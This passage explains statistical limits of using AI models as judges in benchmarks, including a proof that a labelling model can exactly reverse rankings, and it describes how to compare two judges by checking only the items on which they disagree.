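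The theorem leaves two ways to do better. One is to sample more cleverly, such as by tier, although in the paper's experiments this rarely brought gains above a factor of two over ordinary sampling by group. The other is to find tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, such as those where a judge can check a long calculation against a trusted answer or run a unit test.

Skipping human labels altogether is unsafe. Dorner and colleagues also prove that if one model supplies the labels for a test with two possible answers per question, and every tested model is right whenever the labelling model is right, the ranking is exactly reversed. The tested models disagree with the labelling model only where it is wrong, so each additional right answer lowers a model's score by one point.

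### Reading only the items on which two judges differ

If the aim is only to find out which of two judges is better, people need to check only the items on which the judges differ, because the others cannot affect the gap between their scores. For two judges that differ on 36 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, 36 checks would show which is more accurate on that benchmark, though the lead might still be too small to hold up on new items.

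With more judges, people have to read every item on which any two differ. These items are not a random sample, so they cannot show how many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. A developer who wants both a ranking and an error rate should set aside part of the budget for a random sample. Improving the accuracy of each score separately is not a reliable way to find the best judge. In ranking experiments, Liu and colleagues found that methods with smaller errors for individual systems were not always better at picking the best one.
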